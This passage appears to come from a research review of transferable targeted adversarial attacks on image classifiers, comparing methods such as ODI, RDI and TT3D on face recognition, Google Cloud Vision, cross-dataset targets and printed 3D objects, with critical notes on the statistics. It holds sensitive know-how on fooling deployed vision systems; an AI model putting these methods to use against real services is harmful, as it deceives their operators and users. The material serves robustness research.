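| DI | 57.0% | 47.2% | 65.2% |
| RDI | 58.4% | 47.8% | 68.0% |
| RDI + VT | 61.4% | 51.4% | 71.4% |
| ODI | 71.8% | 61.8% | 80.6% |
| ODI + VT | 73.0% | 63.0% | 84.2% |

With variance tuning (VT) in both attacks, replacing RDI with ODI added at least 11.6 points on every victim model, or 58 of 500 pairs, which is too many to be sampling error. Adding VT to ODI gained only 1.2 points, or six pairs, on each of the first two victims, so it may not help there. In dodging, ODI with VT averaged 93.9% and RDI with VT averaged 86.7%. Most of that gain came from GhostNet, since RDI with VT already exceeded 90% on the other two victims.

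The success rates are hard to compare with those on ImageNet because they depend on the threshold for accepting a pair, which Byun's team doesn't state. A looser threshold makes impersonation easier and dodging harder. The differences between attacks are more meaningful, provided that the threshold for each victim model stayed the same throughout. But the baseline is again RDI with its narrow range of sizes, so the table doesn't show whether scaling a flat image over a wider range would have worked as well as rendering.

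### A commercial image-labelling service

Zhao and colleagues tested targeted adversarial images on Google Cloud Vision about five years ago. They generated the images using an ensemble of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception-v3, with DI, TI, momentum and 300 iterations. They started from 100 photographs that the service had labelled correctly.

The service returned up to ten labels per image, each with a confidence of at least 50%. The team counted an attack as a targeted success if the target class appeared anywhere on the list, and as an untargeted success if the true class was missing from it. Google's labels don't match ImageNet's exactly, so the team treated labels with similar meanings as the same.

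| Loss | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 7% | 51% |
| Poincaré + triplet | 8% | 44% |
| Logit | 18% | 51% |

With only 100 images, the 95% interval for the logit loss runs from about 12% to 27%. The logit loss probably does outperform cross-entropy and the Poincaré loss, but those two differ by only one image.

The scoring affects both columns. Accepting any of ten labels, or a near-synonym, is a looser test than requiring the top label to match. But some ImageNet classes, such as particular dog breeds, may have no counterpart among the service's labels, in which case no attack could succeed. The untargeted column may also include labels that fell below 50% confidence only because the picture was noisier. Sending the same photographs with random noise of equal size would show how many labels drop for that reason.

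The 18% applies to the service as it was then, and both the attacks and the service may have improved since. The 13 test models in the 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues don't include a commercial service, so it doesn't provide a newer figure.

### When the victim has different classes

An attacker with an ImageNet surrogate can only aim at ImageNet's 1,000 classes, but a real system may use others. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer When the Source and Target Models Have...*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues tested attacks in which the surrogate has no class for the target. The attacker instead aims at a proxy, a class that the surrogate has and that the victim tends to confuse with the target. For example, if the victim labels many pictures of geysers "hot spring", "geyser" can stand in for "hot spring".

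To find such pairs, the team ran clean images of the surrogate's classes through the victim and recorded its labels. The method therefore needs some queries, but none with adversarial images. The team notes that an attacker could often guess the pairs, because most are intuitive.

In one experiment, the team sorted ImageNet classes into 30 broad groups and trained the surrogates on 15 of them and the victims on the other 15. In another, the surrogates knew ImageNet and the victims knew Places365, a dataset of 365 kinds of scene. The team compared a momentum attack on the surrogate's output with an attack on its intermediate features, which uses extra classifiers trained to recognise the proxy class from those features. Both ran for 10 iterations on several surrogates at once, with a budget of 16/255. Some of the targeted success rates were:

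| Victim's classes | Target | Proxy | Momentum attack | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 groups | Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 6.2% | 65.3% |
| 15 groups | Snake | Lizard | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| 15 groups | Large vehicle | Boat | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Places365 | Campsite | Mountain tent | 2.0% | 59.5% |
| Places365 | Hot spring | Geyser | 0.1% | 6.6% |

On Places365, the feature attack averaged 43.7% for eight targets that also exist in ImageNet and 26.4% for twelve that don't. An arbitrary target would probably do worse, because the team chose pairs of classes that matched strongly. Even a close match on clean images is evidently not enough, since boats and geysers both made poor proxies.

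Neither attack used input diversification, so these results provide little evidence about it. Momentum alone barely produces targeted transfer even when both models share the same classes. Running a 300-iteration attack with DI or ODI towards the same proxies would show how much of the momentum attack's weakness comes from the class mismatch.

### Objects that fool a camera

Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) aimed to produce a real object that different classifiers would all give the same wrong label, in *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*. ODI uses 3D objects only to improve a flat image. Byun's team tested ODI only on digital images, so it is unknown whether its random views would also help a printed image fool a classifier when photographed.

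The method of Huang and colleagues, TT3D, starts from a few photographs of an object taken from different sides. It reconstructs the object as a neural radiance field, a model that gives the colour and density at each point in space, and converts that into a mesh. The colours come from a grid of stored features and a small network that turns those features into colours. The attack then solves

$$\min_{M'}\;\mathbb{E}_v\big[J(R_v(M'),t)\big]+\beta\,D(M',M)$$

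Here $M$ is the original object, $M'$ the altered one, and $R_v$ the picture of it from viewpoint $v$. $J$ is the cross-entropy loss, $D$ measures how much the appearance and shape have changed, and $\beta$ is the weight on $D$. The attack changes the colours indirectly, by adjusting the feature grid and the small network, and also moves the vertices slightly.

The team tested this digitally on 100 objects, each from 100 random viewpoints. With ResNet-101 as the surrogate, the average shares of views that received the target label were:

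| How the attack changes the colours | On the surrogate | On ten other models |
|---|---|---|
| Sets each vertex's colour directly | 99.9% | 3.3% |
| Adjusts the small network | 56.9% | 33.0% |
| Adjusts the feature grid | 80.9% | 52.9% |
| Adjusts both | 89.0% | 65.4% |

The attack that best fits the surrogate transfers worst to other models. It also works on the surrogate from nearly every viewpoint, so an attack can survive changes of viewpoint without transferring. On one surrogate, most of ODI's gain came from moving the camera, but ODI also uses momentum, a blurred gradient and the logit loss. Adjusting the grid and network probably helps because neighbouring points share features, which makes it harder to produce a separate speckle at each vertex. In the TT3D paper, direct colour changes were reported to look like meaningless noise, while TT3D's changes looked more meaningful and left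 the object closer to the original.

Huang and colleagues also rendered the finished objects in two other programs. The average on the ten other models fell substantially, from 65.4% to 48.7% in MeshLab and 47.9% in Blender, although they report no significant loss.

For the physical test, the team printed 20 objects, ten for each of two surrogates, and filmed each one from all sides against three backgrounds. The success rate is the share of frames that received the target label, averaged here over the backgrounds:

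| Surrogate | Printed, on the surrogate | Printed, on ten other models | Digital, on ten other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 83.1% | 51.6% | 65.4% |
| DenseNet-121 | 82.4% | 38.1% | 51.1% |

Individual results on the other models ranged from 21.2% to 90.4%. Each video supplied 200 frames, but frames of the same object are far from independent, so the effective sample size is closer to the ten objects than to the 2,000 frames. If each object either always worked or never did, a rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 16 points. These results show that physical targeted transfer is possible, but not how often it would work with new objects.

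### Captions and text prompts

Models that combine pictures with text are harder to score because they don't have to choose from a fixed list of classes. Huang's team gave pictures of its digital objects to BLIP, a model that writes captions, and counted a success if the caption contained the target label, which happened for 32.3% of 300 pictures. A detector that searches a picture for objects named in text found the target class, with a score above 0.5, in 76.9% of cases. The detector's task is easier because it is given the names to look for, while BLIP has to produce the right word itself. Matching words in captions also misses synonyms and counts captions that mention the target only in passing. Both tests used a plain white background, which left nothing else for the models to describe.

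Wang and colleagues list data augmentation and momentum among the techniques that researchers use to transfer attacks between vision-language models, so the basic methods are similar to those in image classification. But their benchmark covers only image classifiers, and its rankings may not hold for models that answer in text.

### From a test file to a working system

A real attacker usually has to save the adversarial image as a file, and a website may then compress it further, removing some of the perturbation's fine detail. TI's smoother perturbations might lose less to compression, but none of the experiments above isolates that effect.

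The system may also crop or resize the picture in ways the attacker doesn't know. Attacks that vary the image's size should handle this better, as long as the changes stay within the range the attack covered. The Google test is valuable despite its small sample because it included whatever preprocessing the service applied. The printed objects were tested with real cameras and lighting, but the team ran the frames through ordinary research classifiers.

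Visible changes matter more if a person looks at the picture before the system does. Attacks on flat images have a fixed limit on how much they can change the picture, but TT3D only penalizes visible change. Weakening that penalty raised its success rate above 80% on most models but made the objects look less natural.

Halving the budget makes flat attacks less visible, at a cost that depends heavily on the number of surrogates. Zhao's team measured this for the logit attack over ten target classes, either with ResNet-50 alone or with four ResNets of different depths:

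| Surrogates | Victim | Budget 16/255 | Budget 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | DenseNet-121 | 75.9% | 44.5% |
| ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | 72.5% | 46.8% |
| Four ResNets | DenseNet-121 | 99.4% | 92.6% |
| Four ResNets | VGG-16 | 97.7% | 87.0% |

An attacker with several good surrogates can therefore make the changes much fainter and still succeed most of the time on these two victims. However, both victims are ordinary ImageNet classifiers with the same classes as the surrogates. The success rate in the Google test was far lower, even with four surrogates and the full budget.
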